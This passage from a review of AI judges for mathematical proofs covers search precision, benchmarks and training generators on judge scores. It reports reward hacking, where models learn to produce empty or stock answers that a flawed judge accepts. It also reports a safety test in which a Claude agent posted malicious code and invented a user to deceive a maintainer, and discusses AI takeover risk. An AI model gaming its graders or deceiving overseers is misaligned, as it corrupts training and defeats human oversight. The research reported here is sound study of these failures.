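| Proof the system chose | 35 | 36 |

Revision raised the final score on the IMO but not on the USAMO. On the USAMO, the best proofs among the first 32 already totaled 36 points, ten more than a single attempt scored. Revision then produced a six-point proof for the second problem, where the previous best was worth two points. But the knockout selected a two-point proof instead, apparently because of style, so revision added nothing to the final score. On the IMO, revision raised the best available total by 11 points, and the system chose a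 best proof every time.

Some of these figures are inconsistent. The best of 32 proofs can't be worse than one of them, so the IMO scores of 27 and 24 must come from different runs or different marking. Chen and colleagues also list a perfect proof of the sixth USAMO problem from the start in their table, but write in their notes that revision produced it by the fourth round. If the notes are right, revision contributed more on the USAMO than the table shows.

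Moshkov and colleagues provide a larger comparison, using 30 problems worth 210 points and a separate jury of models to mark the results. Choosing the highest-ranked of the 384 first-round proofs for each problem scored 158 points, and the full search scored 188, so revision recovered more than half of the 52 missing points. The comparison is approximate because one model ranked the proofs for the lower score and two ranked them for the higher one. The test set also favours revision, because the team deliberately included ten problems that an earlier version of the search had solved only between its third and eighth rounds.

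At IMO 2026 itself, revision mattered less. Three of the four correct proofs came from the first round and the other from the second.

More samples from the same model helped very little. The next table shows the score from choosing the highest-ranked first-round proof when different models wrote the candidates. The token counts cover only proof writing.

| First-round proofs per problem | Tokens | Points out of 210 |
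|---|---|---|
| 128 from the reinforcement-learning model | 0.76 billion | 135 |
| 256 from the same model | 1.59 billion | 139 |
| 128 from that model and 64 from the fine-tuned model | 1.55 billion | 159 |

Adding a different model gained 24 points, while doubling the samples gained 4 for about the same computation. The two models solved different problems. With 128 proofs from each model, the judge accepted proofs for 18 problems, and 12 of those had accepted proofs from only one model. On any one question, adding a second model still can't raise the precision ceiling above the better model's.

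Several plausible refinements didn't improve Nemotron's final results, including showing the generator other attempts at the same problem (as MaxProof does) and dropping weak candidates early. Aggressive filtering sometimes removed proofs that would later have led to correct ones.

Selection can still make a large difference when the pool is big and most of it is wrong. Mahdavi and colleagues tested a method for pools of hundreds of proofs. It runs a knockout tournament, then scores the survivors repeatedly. In a preliminary test, it chose a correct proof 50% of the time, while their baseline never did.

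### Screening 700 open problems

Olympiad problems are known to have solutions that a talented student can find in a few hours. Attempts on open research problems are usually much less likely to succeed. Google DeepMind ran its research agent Aletheia, which writes, judges and revises proofs in ordinary language, on 700 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the project settled 13 of them, five with apparently new solutions and eight with solutions already in the literature. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) counts four new solutions.

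These totals show how strict the judge would have to be, but not its precision, which also depends on how many wrong answers it accepted. Suppose the agent gave one answer to each of the 700 problems, 13 were correct, and the judge accepted all 13.

| False accept rate | Answers accepted | Share correct | Share correct and new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82 | 16% | 6% |
| 1% | 20 | 65% | 25% |
| 0.1% | 14 | 95% | 37% |

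At a false accept rate of 10%, which would be respectable on many of the proof benchmarks, experts would have to read about six accepted answers to find one correct one, because the base rate of correct answers is low.

A stricter judge would help with the last column only up to a point, because a correct proof of a known result passes any test of correctness. Liu describes another case from January 2026, when GPT-5.2 Pro proved an Erdős problem that had already appeared in a 2012 Chinese team selection test. Finding the earlier appearance requires searching the literature rather than reading the proof more closely.

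Precision becomes harder to measure as the output grows. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an internal model that had attempted about 4,000 problems. According to Liu, about half were unverified at release. Within days, the company withdrew three because of a sign error and revised fourteen. Those 17 are 2.4% of the total, which is only a minimum for the share needing correction, because most of the manuscripts had had few readers by then. Nie and colleagues found mistakes in all 11 manuscripts they examined, which suggests that many more need correction.

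### First Proof

First Proof is a series of tests in which mathematicians contribute problems from their own unpublished research. In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published the first batch in *First Proof* (2026). It had ten questions, whose answers they knew but kept encrypted, and anyone could work on them for a week. The organisers treated the first batch as an informal experiment and the second as a formal benchmark. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes tests of four systems, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three academic harnesses, which are programs that call publicly available models and coordinate their work.

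For the second batch, expert referees counted a proof as correct if it needed only minor revisions, the usual standard of a mathematics journal. Some proofs were borderline, so the scores are ranges. The table's results for the first batch come from Liu, those for the second from Howlett (2026), *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, and those for the third from *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026).

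| Batch | System | Correct out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | OpenAI internal model | about 5 |
| February 2026 | Aletheia | 6 |
| June 2026 | ChatGPT-5.5 Pro | 4–5 |
| June 2026 | ETH Zurich and Aarhus harness | 6–7 |
| October 2026 | ProofCouncil | 9 |
| October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| October 2026 | MerLean | 4 |
| October 2026 | Siege (with Claude Opus 5.5) | 3 |
| October 2026 | Humanize (open-weight) | 0 |

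Each batch had different problems, so a higher score in October doesn't by itself show progress since June. Within a batch, systems could easily differ by one or two problems by chance.

Aletheia's success rate depended heavily on the choice of problems. Assessors accepted its solutions to six of the ten problems in the first batch of First Proof, but it found new solutions to fewer than 1% of the Erdős problems. Every First Proof problem had a proof of moderate size that its authors had already found, while many of the Erdős problems may have no proof that current methods can reach.

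The June results give the closest comparison between a model with and without extra judging. The ETH Zurich and Aarhus harness runs the same ChatGPT model but lets it consult others, including Claude and Gemini, when it gets stuck. This gained about two problems, at a significant cost according to Howlett. ChatGPT-5.5 Pro already combines several models internally, so the comparison shows the gain from more checking and more varied models, not the gain over no judging at all. The number of problems solved by at least one of the four systems was also six or seven, so the other three added at most one to the best system's total.

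Liu describes similar comparisons on individual problems. On a question about algebraic groups, GPT-5.5 Pro gave a wrong proof, while Rethlas, a loop of generating and judging built on GPT-5.5, produced a correct one in 44 minutes. GPT-6 Astra failed to find a new proof of a known theorem even with expert guidance, while Pharos, a team of agents using the same model, found one by itself in 20 hours. Liu helped develop these systems and selected the examples, so they show that such loops can succeed, but not how often.

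The four systems in the June batch rarely withheld an answer. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) counts 39 solutions out of a possible 40. ChatGPT-5.5 Pro's precision, the share of its submitted answers that were correct, was therefore only 40% to 50%.

Siege was more selective in October, declining five of the ten problems. Scores in that batch ran from −1 to 1 and a declined problem scored 0, so declining could score higher than submitting a bad proof. Three of the five proofs Siege submitted were correct, a precision of 60%, while GPT-6 Astra would have had 70% if it had answered every problem. The proofs Siege chose to submit were still not reliable enough to use without an expert's check.

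## What happens when a model is trained on a judge's scores?

Training on a judge's scores makes a generator write more of what the judge accepts. Random errors in the scores mostly slow training. But if the judge consistently accepts some kind of wrong answer, the generator can learn to produce that kind, and its accuracy may stall or collapse while its scores keep rising.

### From scores to updates

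Reinforcement learning usually makes answers that score above their group's average more likely and the others less likely. The standard method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), converts each answer's reward *r* to an advantage:

advantage = (*r* − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose the generator writes eight answers, two of them correct, and the judge accepts those two and one wrong answer. The average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.48, so each accepted answer gets an advantage of +1.29 and each rejected one gets −0.77. Training reinforces the accepted wrong answer as much as each correct one. If the judge accepts all eight answers, or none, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

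Now suppose the judge errs at random, so that its verdict depends only on whether an answer is correct. Correct answers earn *t* on average, wrong ones earn *f*, and the average reward is *s* = *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*. Before the division by the standard deviation, the average advantages are

correct answers: *t* − *s* = (1 − *p*)(*t* − *f*)

wrong answers: *f* − *s* = −*p*(*t* − *f*)

A perfect judge would give correct answers 1 − *p* and wrong ones −*p*, so random errors multiply the learning signal by *t* − *f*. With the running example's judge (*t* = 0.9, *f* = 0.1) and *p* = 0.2, correct answers get 0.64 instead of 0.8, and wrong ones get −0.16 instead of −0.2.

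Gupta and Joshi note that dividing by the standard deviation adds a further factor. It matters most on hard questions. After the division, the gap between correct and wrong answers is 73% of what a perfect judge would give at *p* = 0.2, but only 26% at *p* = 0.01, where most of the accepted answers are wrong.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how accuracy on one question changes during such training. In their simplest case, with one kind of correct answer and one kind of wrong answer,

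rate of change of *p* = *η* × (*t* − *f*)/*σ* × *p*²(1 − *p*)²

where *η* is the learning rate and *σ* is the standard deviation of the reward. Accuracy rises towards 1 if *t* is greater than *f*, and falls towards 0 if *t* is smaller. With *t* − *f* = 0.5, they estimate that training needs about twice as many steps as with a perfect judge. If the model never answers a question correctly, *p* stays at 0, because training has no correct answer to reinforce.

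They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on Python problems. Unit tests gave the verdicts, and a program flipped some of them at random. The model started at about 12.8% accuracy. Each result below is the average of five runs of 1,410 steps.

| *t* | *f* | *t* − *f* | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
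| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 20.8% |

False acceptances did more harm than false rejections at the same *t* − *f*. This matches the formula, which predicts that, at its starting accuracy, the model learns more than twice as fast from the checker with no false acceptances as from the one with no false rejections. Rad and colleagues conclude that random errors change the speed of training but not its final result. The results are consistent with that, but the runs stopped too early to show that the noisy ones would have caught up.

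### Does the precision ceiling apply to training?

Many training recipes also penalise the model for moving away from its original output, as measured by the KL divergence. Let *β* be the weight of the penalty (unrelated to earlier uses of the letter) and *r*(*y*) the average reward for answer *y*. The best possible trade-off between reward and penalty is a model that writes *y* with a probability proportional to

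(original probability of *y*) × e^(*r*(*y*)/*β*)

Suppose the judge always gives the same verdict on the same answer. Training then multiplies the probability of each accepted answer, relative to each rejected one, by e^(1/*β*). As *β* shrinks to zero, the rejected answers disappear, but the accepted ones, right and wrong, keep their original proportions. The trained model's output therefore approaches that of rejection sampling, as Dorner and colleagues showed. In the limit, the model's accuracy equals the judge's precision, which is also the ceiling for search.

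The ceiling disappears if the judge draws a new random verdict each time it sees an answer, including repeats. A wrong answer then scores only *f* on average, so correct answers gain a factor of e^((*t* − *f*)/*β*) over wrong ones, which grows without limit as *β* shrinks. The table shows the accuracy of the best trade-off for the running example, starting from *p* = 0.2.

| *β* | Same verdict every time | Fresh random verdict every time |
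|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.93 |
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.999 |
| Limit | 0.69 | 1 |

This explains why Rad and colleagues found no ceiling. They assumed that errors are random, in which case wrong answers disappear as the penalty goes to zero.

A real judge usually falls between the two columns, since it accepts some wrong answers nearly every time and others rarely. The outcome then depends on which answers it accepts most reliably. In case B of Iyengar's voting examples, the judge accepts correct answers 60% of the time but the more convincing wrong ones 75% of the time. Overall, *t* is 0.6 and *f* is 0.47, so *t* − *f* is positive, which suggests that training should help. As *β* shrinks, accuracy first rises from 0.40 to 0.42, but then falls to 0.20 at *β* = 0.1 and to zero as *β* approaches zero. The average reward keeps rising throughout. This drop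 in accuracy corresponds to the decline in best-of-*N*.

Dorner and colleagues proved their result for a single question with a discrete set of possible answers, a fixed pass-or-fail judge, and a model that reaches the exact optimum. They say only that it "suggests" the ceiling also limits training. Real training stops before the optimum and uses one model for many questions, so what the model learns from reliable verdicts on one question may improve its answers to another. Some recipes also have no penalty (*β* = 0), so any mixture of accepted answers earns the full reward, even if all of them are wrong.

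If training did reach this limit, searching afterwards with the same judge would add nothing, because the judge would accept every answer the trained model wrote and could no longer separate the correct ones from the wrong ones.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

An error is exploitable if it depends on a feature of the response that the model can learn to produce. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied such errors by building them into a checker. They trained two small open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B, to add and subtract long decimals. With a correct checker, both models' accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90% in 500 steps.

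Moderate random errors by the checker delayed training without much effect on final accuracy. Systematic false rejections had a similar effect. In an extreme case, the checker rejected every answer in English, which at first included almost all of Qwen's answers. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic.

Systematic false acceptances did more lasting damage. One version of the checker accepted answers that were close to the true value. By about step 50, it accepted nearly every wrong answer the model wrote. All the answers in a group then received the same reward, so the advantages fell to zero and accuracy stopped improving.

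Other versions of the checker accepted any response that contained a particular word. Accuracy after training depended on the style of answer in which that word usually appeared. One word was common in ordinary worked solutions, and training with a checker that accepted it gave 64.3% accuracy, compared with 85.6% for a correct checker. Another was typical of answers in which the model made up the result of a calculation, and accuracy fell to 0.6%.

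To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues averaged the advantages that a correct checker would have given to responses containing a rewarded phrase. This average, which they call the conditional advantage, is positive if responses with the phrase are correct more often than the model's other responses to the same questions. The conditional advantage and how common the phrase was before training together roughly predicted what would happen.

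| Phrase before training | Positive conditional advantage | Negative conditional advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Common | Accuracy levels off early | Accuracy collapses |
| Rare | Phrase spreads, then accuracy levels off | Phrase fades, with little effect |

The false accept rate at the start of training can't predict these outcomes. In one test, the team halved the range of near misses that the checker accepted by limiting it to one side of the true value. This lowered the initial false accept rate but made the trained models less accurate, especially OLMo. A one-sided range probably rewards a model for consistently guessing too high or too low.

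Using a correct checker on one step in ten was enough to keep a model improving, though more slowly, when it would otherwise have levelled off. To prevent a collapse, the team had to use it on every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the rewarded habit and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

These errors were artificial, but Gupta and Joshi's October 2026 survey includes training runs in which models found errors in real judges. With one yes-or-no judge, 5 of 10 runs on MATH collapsed, mostly into empty responses that the judge accepted. The models settled on these within about 170 steps. In another experiment, 94% of a model's responses became the same stock phrase. In a third, the scores of a fine-tuned judge that wrote critiques stopped tracking true accuracy at around step 450. A verifier that output only a number withstood the same kind of training.

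A judge can make many systematic errors that the model never learns to exploit. In the arithmetic experiments, a word that earned a reward only half the time did not come to dominate the model's answers. Gupta and Joshi also describe training with incomplete unit tests, which raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.20. The share of wrong programs that the tests accepted did not grow over 800 steps, so the model apparently wasn't learning to exploit the gaps in the tests.

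### Why some studies find noisy rewards harmless

Some of the 58 studies in the survey conclude that an imperfect checker is good enough, while others call noisy data destructive. They disagree mostly because they tested different kinds of error.

Most of the reassuring results come from experiments that flipped rewards at random. In one, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% when trained on clean rewards. Flipping 40% of rewards makes *t* = 0.6 and *f* = 0.4, so *t* − *f* is still positive. With 50% flipped, *t* − *f* is zero, and the model learned nothing.

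One of the studies that found serious harm replaced correct answer keys with the model's own wrong answers. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were. Such a key rewards the same mistake every time the model makes it, so the error doesn't average out over repeated attempts.

Random errors can also harm training. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped, even though *t* − *f* was 0.4, for which the formula predicts only slower learning. In another study, random flips reduced accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. That study used a fixed amount of training and a KL penalty, which leaves less opportunity to recover. With a penalty of *β* = 0.2 in the running example, a perfect judge would bring accuracy to 0.97 and the judge with random errors would bring it to 0.93, however long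 training continued.

The evidence also depends heavily on one family of models, since 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model used a version of Qwen. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, compared with 29.1 points from correct ones. When given the first 60% of each problem in that test, it could reproduce the rest for more than half of them, so it had probably seen the test during its original training. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse. Training Qwen2.5-7B failed when half the rewards were flipped, which suggests that the reward did matter in that experiment, but other models may not tolerate as much noise.

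### How DeepSeekMath-V2 trained its judge and proof writer

A team can retrain the judge as the generator improves, to try to correct the judge's errors before the generator exploits them. Shao and colleagues did this for DeepSeekMath-V2, which solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems.

They started with 17,503 contest problems that call for proofs. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote proofs, and experts gave a sample of them 0, 0.5 or 1. The team then trained a judge to write an analysis of each proof and give it a mark, with the reward

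1 − |judge's mark − expert's mark|

A judge could earn the full reward by giving a flawed proof the right mark while describing an error that wasn't there. To prevent this, experts also marked a set of the judge's analyses, and the team used these marks to train a second judge, the meta-verifier. It checks whether the errors described in an analysis exist and justify the mark given to the proof. The team then multiplied the first judge's original reward by the meta-verifier's mark for the analysis.

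The average quality score of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the first judge's marks stayed the same. The rise may overstate the real improvement, because the meta-verifier assigned those quality scores and the first judge had been trained on the meta-verifier's scores. Better analyses are useful in revision, where the generator uses them to fix its proofs. But since the marks were no more accurate, this result gives no reason to think the judge accepted fewer wrong proofs.

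Next, the team trained the proof writer. When they had simply prompted a model to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the judge could easily find flaws. They therefore rewarded both parts:

reward = 0.76 × (judge's mark for the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-assessment) × (mark for the self-analysis)

The accuracy of the self-assessment is 1 minus the difference between the writer's mark and the judge's. The table shows the reward when the self-analysis gets full marks.

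| Judge's mark for the proof | Writer's own mark | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

If the judge marks a proof wrong, the writer gets a higher reward for admitting the error. But if the proof has a flaw that the judge has missed, admitting it lowers the writer's reward from 1.00 to 0.76. The formula therefore rewards agreement with the judge, which is the same as honesty only when the judge is right.

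On 91 problems at the level of a Chinese high-school league, the trained writer did better than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five areas of mathematics. Shao and colleagues marked these proofs with their own judge, by majority vote over eight readings. Using that judge favours the writer, which was trained on its scores. Experts marked the contest proofs, so those results are better evidence that the writer had improved at mathematics, but they reflect both training and a very large search.

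As the writer improved, its mistakes became harder for the judge to find, so the team needed new labelled proofs. They automated the labelling:

1. The judge analyses each new proof several times.
2. The meta-verifier checks every analysis that reports an error, also several times. An analysis counts as valid if most of the checks confirm it.
3. If enough valid analyses give the lowest mark that the proof received, that mark becomes the label.
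4. If no analysis reports a valid error, the label is 1. The team discards unclear cases or sends them to experts.

These labels replaced all human marking in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues say the labels agreed well with expert judgment but give no figure. The procedure can catch an error that the judge finds only occasionally. If the judge never finds the error, however, the proof gets a label of 1 and the next judge is trained to accept it. The writer may miss the same errors, because its training in each round starts from a copy of the judge.

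### Can judges keep up with the models they grade?

In November 2026, Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training models on human ratings, warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He defined a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals while people are powerless to stop them (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) connects the warning to training that rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and reports that models are learning to game the grading. In an interview published a few days later, Christiano put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than 1% (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

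Field reports that Christiano's example was a safety test by the UK AI Security Institute. A Claude agent posted malicious code on a public software site to complete a task, then invented a second user to persuade the human maintainer that the code was acceptable. The case shows that a model may deceive a person who could stop it from reaching a goal, but it does not show that errors in the model's training rewards caused the behaviour.

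The experiments on exploitable errors support part of Christiano's argument. Models do learn to produce answers that a grader wrongly accepts, sometimes within a few hundred training steps. But most of these models were small, and they came to write useless answers rather than seek power. Whether such behaviour could lead to a takeover depends on how far models generalise from it and how much they can do without supervision, and studies of judges on mathematics can't settle either question.

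Retraining a judge may keep it useful for some time. In an experiment described by Gupta and Joshi, researchers searched for short pieces of text that made a judge accept wrong answers, then retrained the judge to reject them. During later training runs, false acceptances fell from an average of 655 to 42, and none of the eight collapses seen with the original judge recurred. But a new search found other text that made the retrained judges accept between 8.75% and 31% of wrong answers.

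A stronger judge can also help. When a weak judge scored answers against medical rubrics, the share of newly awarded points that went to criteria the answers didn't meet grew from 39% to 65% during training. With a strong judge, the share did not grow. However, when other models compared the answers without the rubric, they preferred those from before training on 78.4% of prompts. The strong judge applied the criteria more accurately, but the criteria left out much of what makes an answer good.

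Christiano's position, as Patel summarizes it, allows for some of this progress: better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but no single current method has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. Much of the disagreement is about what happens once models surpass the people who check them. The researchers who repaired the yes-or-no judge could tell that an empty response was wrong, but retraining a judge on proofs that no expert can follow would require another way to find its mistakes.

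## What can raise the cap?

At the precision ceiling, the odds that a search returns a correct answer are *p*/(1 − *p*) × *t*/*f*, where *t* and *f* are the rates at which the judge accepts correct and incorrect answers. Raising the ceiling therefore requires a higher base rate *p* or a higher ratio *t*/*f*. Making a judge stricter isn't enough, because if *t* and *f* both halve, the ceiling stays the same and each acceptance takes twice as many candidates. Known answers and formal proof lower *f* the most, while training a judge sometimes only makes it stricter.

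### References and marking schemes

Mahdavi and colleagues measured how much a rubric helps a judge that uses their OPC prompt. The rubric was a marking scheme for proofs and the expected answer for problems with a numerical answer. The table shows the precision of two judges when each judge's verdict is the majority of five readings.

| Judge | Test | Without rubric | With rubric | Change in *t*/*f* |
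|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Final answers (Challenge-19) | 60% | 92% | × 7.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | Proofs (VerProofBench) | 39% | 61% | × 2.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | Proofs (VerProofArena) | 23% | 24% | × 1.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Final answers (Challenge-19) | 86% | 99.6% | × 41 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Proofs (VerProofBench) | 74% | 80% | × 1.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Proofs (VerProofArena) | 46% | 44% | × 0.9 |

The last column follows from the precision figures, because on a fixed test set the odds that an accepted candidate is correct are proportional to *t*/*f*. (The 41 is very rough, since it depends on a handful of false acceptances.)

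With the expected answer in the prompt, the judges only had to compare two numbers, so the jump on final answers doesn't show that they got better at mathematics. With a marking scheme, a judge still has to decide whether each step of the proof holds. The scheme helped Qwen3-30B on VerProofBench, where *f* fell from about 0.40 to 0.15 and *t* from 0.91 to 0.85. But GPT-OSS-120B had higher precision there without a scheme than Qwen3-30B had with one, and neither judge gained much on VerProofArena. Mahdavi and colleagues don't explain why the results differ between the two proof sets.

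Reference material seems to help mainly when a proof is well written but its mathematics is flawed. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) examined the 20 cases in which grades differed most, by at least four points out of seven. In 80% of them, the proof was polished but had a fundamental logical error. A reference is less useful when a proof uses a different approach. *RefGrader* (2025) argues that a judge that can solve a problem one way may still be unable to give fair partial credit to another approach. It reports that judges grade substantially better when they work through several steps with a set of candidate reference solutions.

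A reference answer is usually missing when a large search would be most useful. People sample a thousand candidates because they expect very few to be correct, and a problem that hard often has no known solution. References are more useful beforehand, when those for solved problems can supply labels to train a judge that will later work without them.

### Training the judge

Mahdavi and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B by reinforcement learning on about 3,000 human-labelled proofs, rewarding each verdict that matched the label. With the OPC prompt, the model's precision rose from 23% to 54% on VerProofArena and from 39% to 74% on VerProofBench. Precision on final-answer problems hardly changed. Half the solutions in the final-answer test had correct answers, so both error rates can be calculated from the published figures.

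| Qwen3-30B on final answers | *t* | *f* | Precision | Ceiling at *p* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPC prompt | 0.67 | 0.44 | 60% | 0.28 |
| OPC prompt, after training | 0.17 | 0.10 | 63% | 0.29 |
| GIMO prompt, no training | 0.16 | 0.08 | 65% | 0.32 |
| OPC prompt with the expected answer | 0.77 | 0.07 | 92% | 0.75 |

Training cut both rates to about a quarter, so the ceiling stayed almost the same. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that the judge learned to recognise stylistic signs of bad proofs, such as missing justifications, rather than to check the mathematics better. The GIMO row supports this, because prompting the untrained model to be strict produced nearly the same rates. The strict prompt also did about as well as training on both proof sets, with precision of 58% and 76%.

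Faulty reasoning in some of the solutions with correct answers could explain the low *t*, as with the earlier Challenge-19 results, but not why a judge that rejected five-sixths of the solutions with correct answers still accepted a tenth of those with wrong ones.

A method that requires no training did slightly better on the same test. Mahdavi and colleagues noticed that a judge often finds the mistake in at least one of several readings, so they had the model compare its own critiques and keep the best. Final-answer precision rose from 60% to 66% for Qwen3-30B and from 86% to 90% for GPT-OSS-120B. On VerProofArena, precision rose by eight or nine points for each judge, while *t* fell from nearly 1 to between 0.91 and 0.94. The method didn't help with choosing the best of several proofs.

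Other judges have improved at judging final answers when trained on balanced labels of that kind. In *Critique to Verify*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had a small model compare candidate solutions with correct ones and write critiques. They kept the critiques whose verdicts matched the known labels, fine-tuned a judge on them, and then rewarded the judge for correct verdicts. To choose an answer, the judge writes 16 critiques of each of 16 solutions. Each solution votes for its own final answer, with a weight of 0.15 plus the share of its critiques that are favourable. The paper reports combined results on five mathematics benchmarks.

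| Way of choosing | 1.5-billion-parameter models | 7-billion-parameter models |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 49.2% | 57.3% |
| Most common answer | 55.7% | 61.8% |
| Vote weighted by the fine-tuned judge | 55.5% | 62.2% |
| Vote weighted by the judge after reinforcement learning | 58.2% | 63.0% |

Reinforcement learning made the judge better at choosing here, but with 256 critiques per question, the gain over a plain vote was only 2.5 and 1.2 points. The judge helped more with deciding when not to answer. Yang and colleagues gave 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining. The smaller system would score 16.4 out of 100 if it answered every question. It scored 32.7 when it declined questions where the solutions with the chosen answer received, on average, less than 20% favourable critiques. The larger system's score rose from 26.0 to 31.3.

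When about 75% of the solutions in its training data were wrong, the judge soon learned to reject nearly everything. Using equal numbers of right and wrong solutions fixed the problem. Training critiques can also contain errors even when their verdicts are right. People checked a small sample of critiques with correct verdicts and found faulty content in about a fifth. DeepSeekMath-V2's meta-verifier targets this kind of error. It improved the judge's analyses but didn't make its marks more accurate.

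Labelled proofs are expensive, so Ospanov and colleagues generate flawed ones automatically. Their pipeline, TROJAN, starts with a correct solution, a marking scheme and a target mark. A model plants errors to lose the chosen points, then critiques and revises the proof until it repeatedly judges that the errors fit the target. Experts who checked 50 of these proofs gave 83% of them a mark within one point of the intended one. Fine-tuning judges on such proofs brought their marks closer to those of experts. Planted errors may still differ from the mistakes that a strong generator makes by itself and that a search would expose.

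Even a clear improvement in a judge's test accuracy may do little for a generator trained on its scores. Gupta and Joshi describe xVerify, a trained judge that was far more accurate than the program Math-Verify at comparing answers. As a reward, it raised the generator's accuracy by only 0.8 points more than Math-Verify did. But in another study they cover, judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made a generator worse than before training, while those at 92% or above improved it.

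### Recomputing and looking things up

A judge with tools can run a calculation instead of predicting its result. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentV-RL*, built such a judge from the small model Qwen3-4B. It reads each solution in two directions:

1. The forward reading plans a series of checks that follow the solution from the problem to the answer.
2. The backward reading starts from the answer and plans checks of what must hold for it to be right. This can catch a solution that reasons smoothly but ignores one of the problem's conditions.
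3. In each reading, the model works through its checks and can run Python code up to three times.
4. Each reading ends with a verdict of true or false. The solution's score is the probability of "true", averaged over both readings.

The team first had a model act out both roles and kept the runs that ended in correct verdicts. They then fine-tuned the judge on 15,000 examples and trained it with reinforcement learning on 50,000 more. In the main test, every judge chose among the same 128 answers from Qwen2.5-7B. Gaokao is the Chinese university entrance exam.

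| Judge | MATH-500 | GSM8K | Gaokao 2023 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary prompt | 72.4% | 92.2% | 51.9% | 36.7% |
| INF-ORM, 70 billion parameters, number only | 55.4% | 91.5% | 44.4% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, step scores | 70.2% | 95.4% | 54.3% | 46.7% |
| Judge with tools | 79.0% | 93.3% | 57.4% | 53.3% |

The paper's headline gain of 25.2 points on MATH-500 is over a weaker reward model. The gain over the same base model with an ordinary prompt was 6.6 points, most of which came from training and the more structured reading. A version without tools scored 77.4%, so running code added only 1.6 points on MATH-500, and it added 2.3 on Gaokao. Access to a search engine added similarly little in the medical study described earlier. The math paper doesn't report *t* and *f*, but every judge chose from the same candidates, so the better choices must come from the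 judge and not from a higher *p*.

The judge can also raise *p* by criticising answers for the generator to revise. One round of revision raised Gaokao accuracy from about 37% to 75.6% with critiques from the judge with tools, and to 64.9% with critiques from ordinary Qwen3-4B. Two more rounds added less than a percentage point. On AIME, accuracy dropped from 40% to 33% in the second round, a difference of only two problems. The judge's base model is much better at mathematics than the generator, so its critiques may supply part of the solution.

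Each verification took an average of 8,349 tokens and 323 seconds, compared with 2,560 tokens and 119 seconds for the ordinary judge. Scoring 128 candidates this way therefore takes over a million tokens per question. With the same number of tokens, the ordinary judge could read every candidate three times, an option the main comparison doesn't include.

For knowledge questions, the team replaced Python with web search and had the judge grade answers to 150 HotpotQA questions, which require combining several facts. It graded 66% correctly, compared with 40% for ordinary Qwen3-4B and 63% for the larger Mistral-Small-24B. Web search made a weak judge much more accurate, but it still misgraded about a third of the answers.

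### Replacing the judge with a proof checker

With formal proof, the Lean proof checker makes the final decision instead of the judge. Someone translates the problem into Lean, the generator writes a formal proof of that statement, and Lean checks every step. For the formal statement, *f* is effectively zero, so the precision ceiling is 1 whenever the generator has some chance of success. However, *t* is lower, because the generator may find a correct argument and fail to formalise it, especially if Lean's library lacks standard results that the argument needs.

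The result can still be wrong for the user if the formal statement doesn't express the original problem. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. One Lean version omits the condition that the set isn't empty, which makes the statement false and therefore unprovable, because an empty set has no point where a maximum could occur. Another version is trivially true because it requires only that for any point *y* there is some point *x* where the function is at least as large, and *x* can simply be *y*. A search would prove this version at once, but the proof would show nothing about maxima.

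One expert can check the statement before the search starts, which takes far less work than reading hundreds of proofs. Jiang and colleagues note, for example, that experts translated the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problems before Google DeepMind's systems attempted them. But if the system translates the problem afresh for each candidate, the search will favour translations that are easy to prove, including any that are trivially true.

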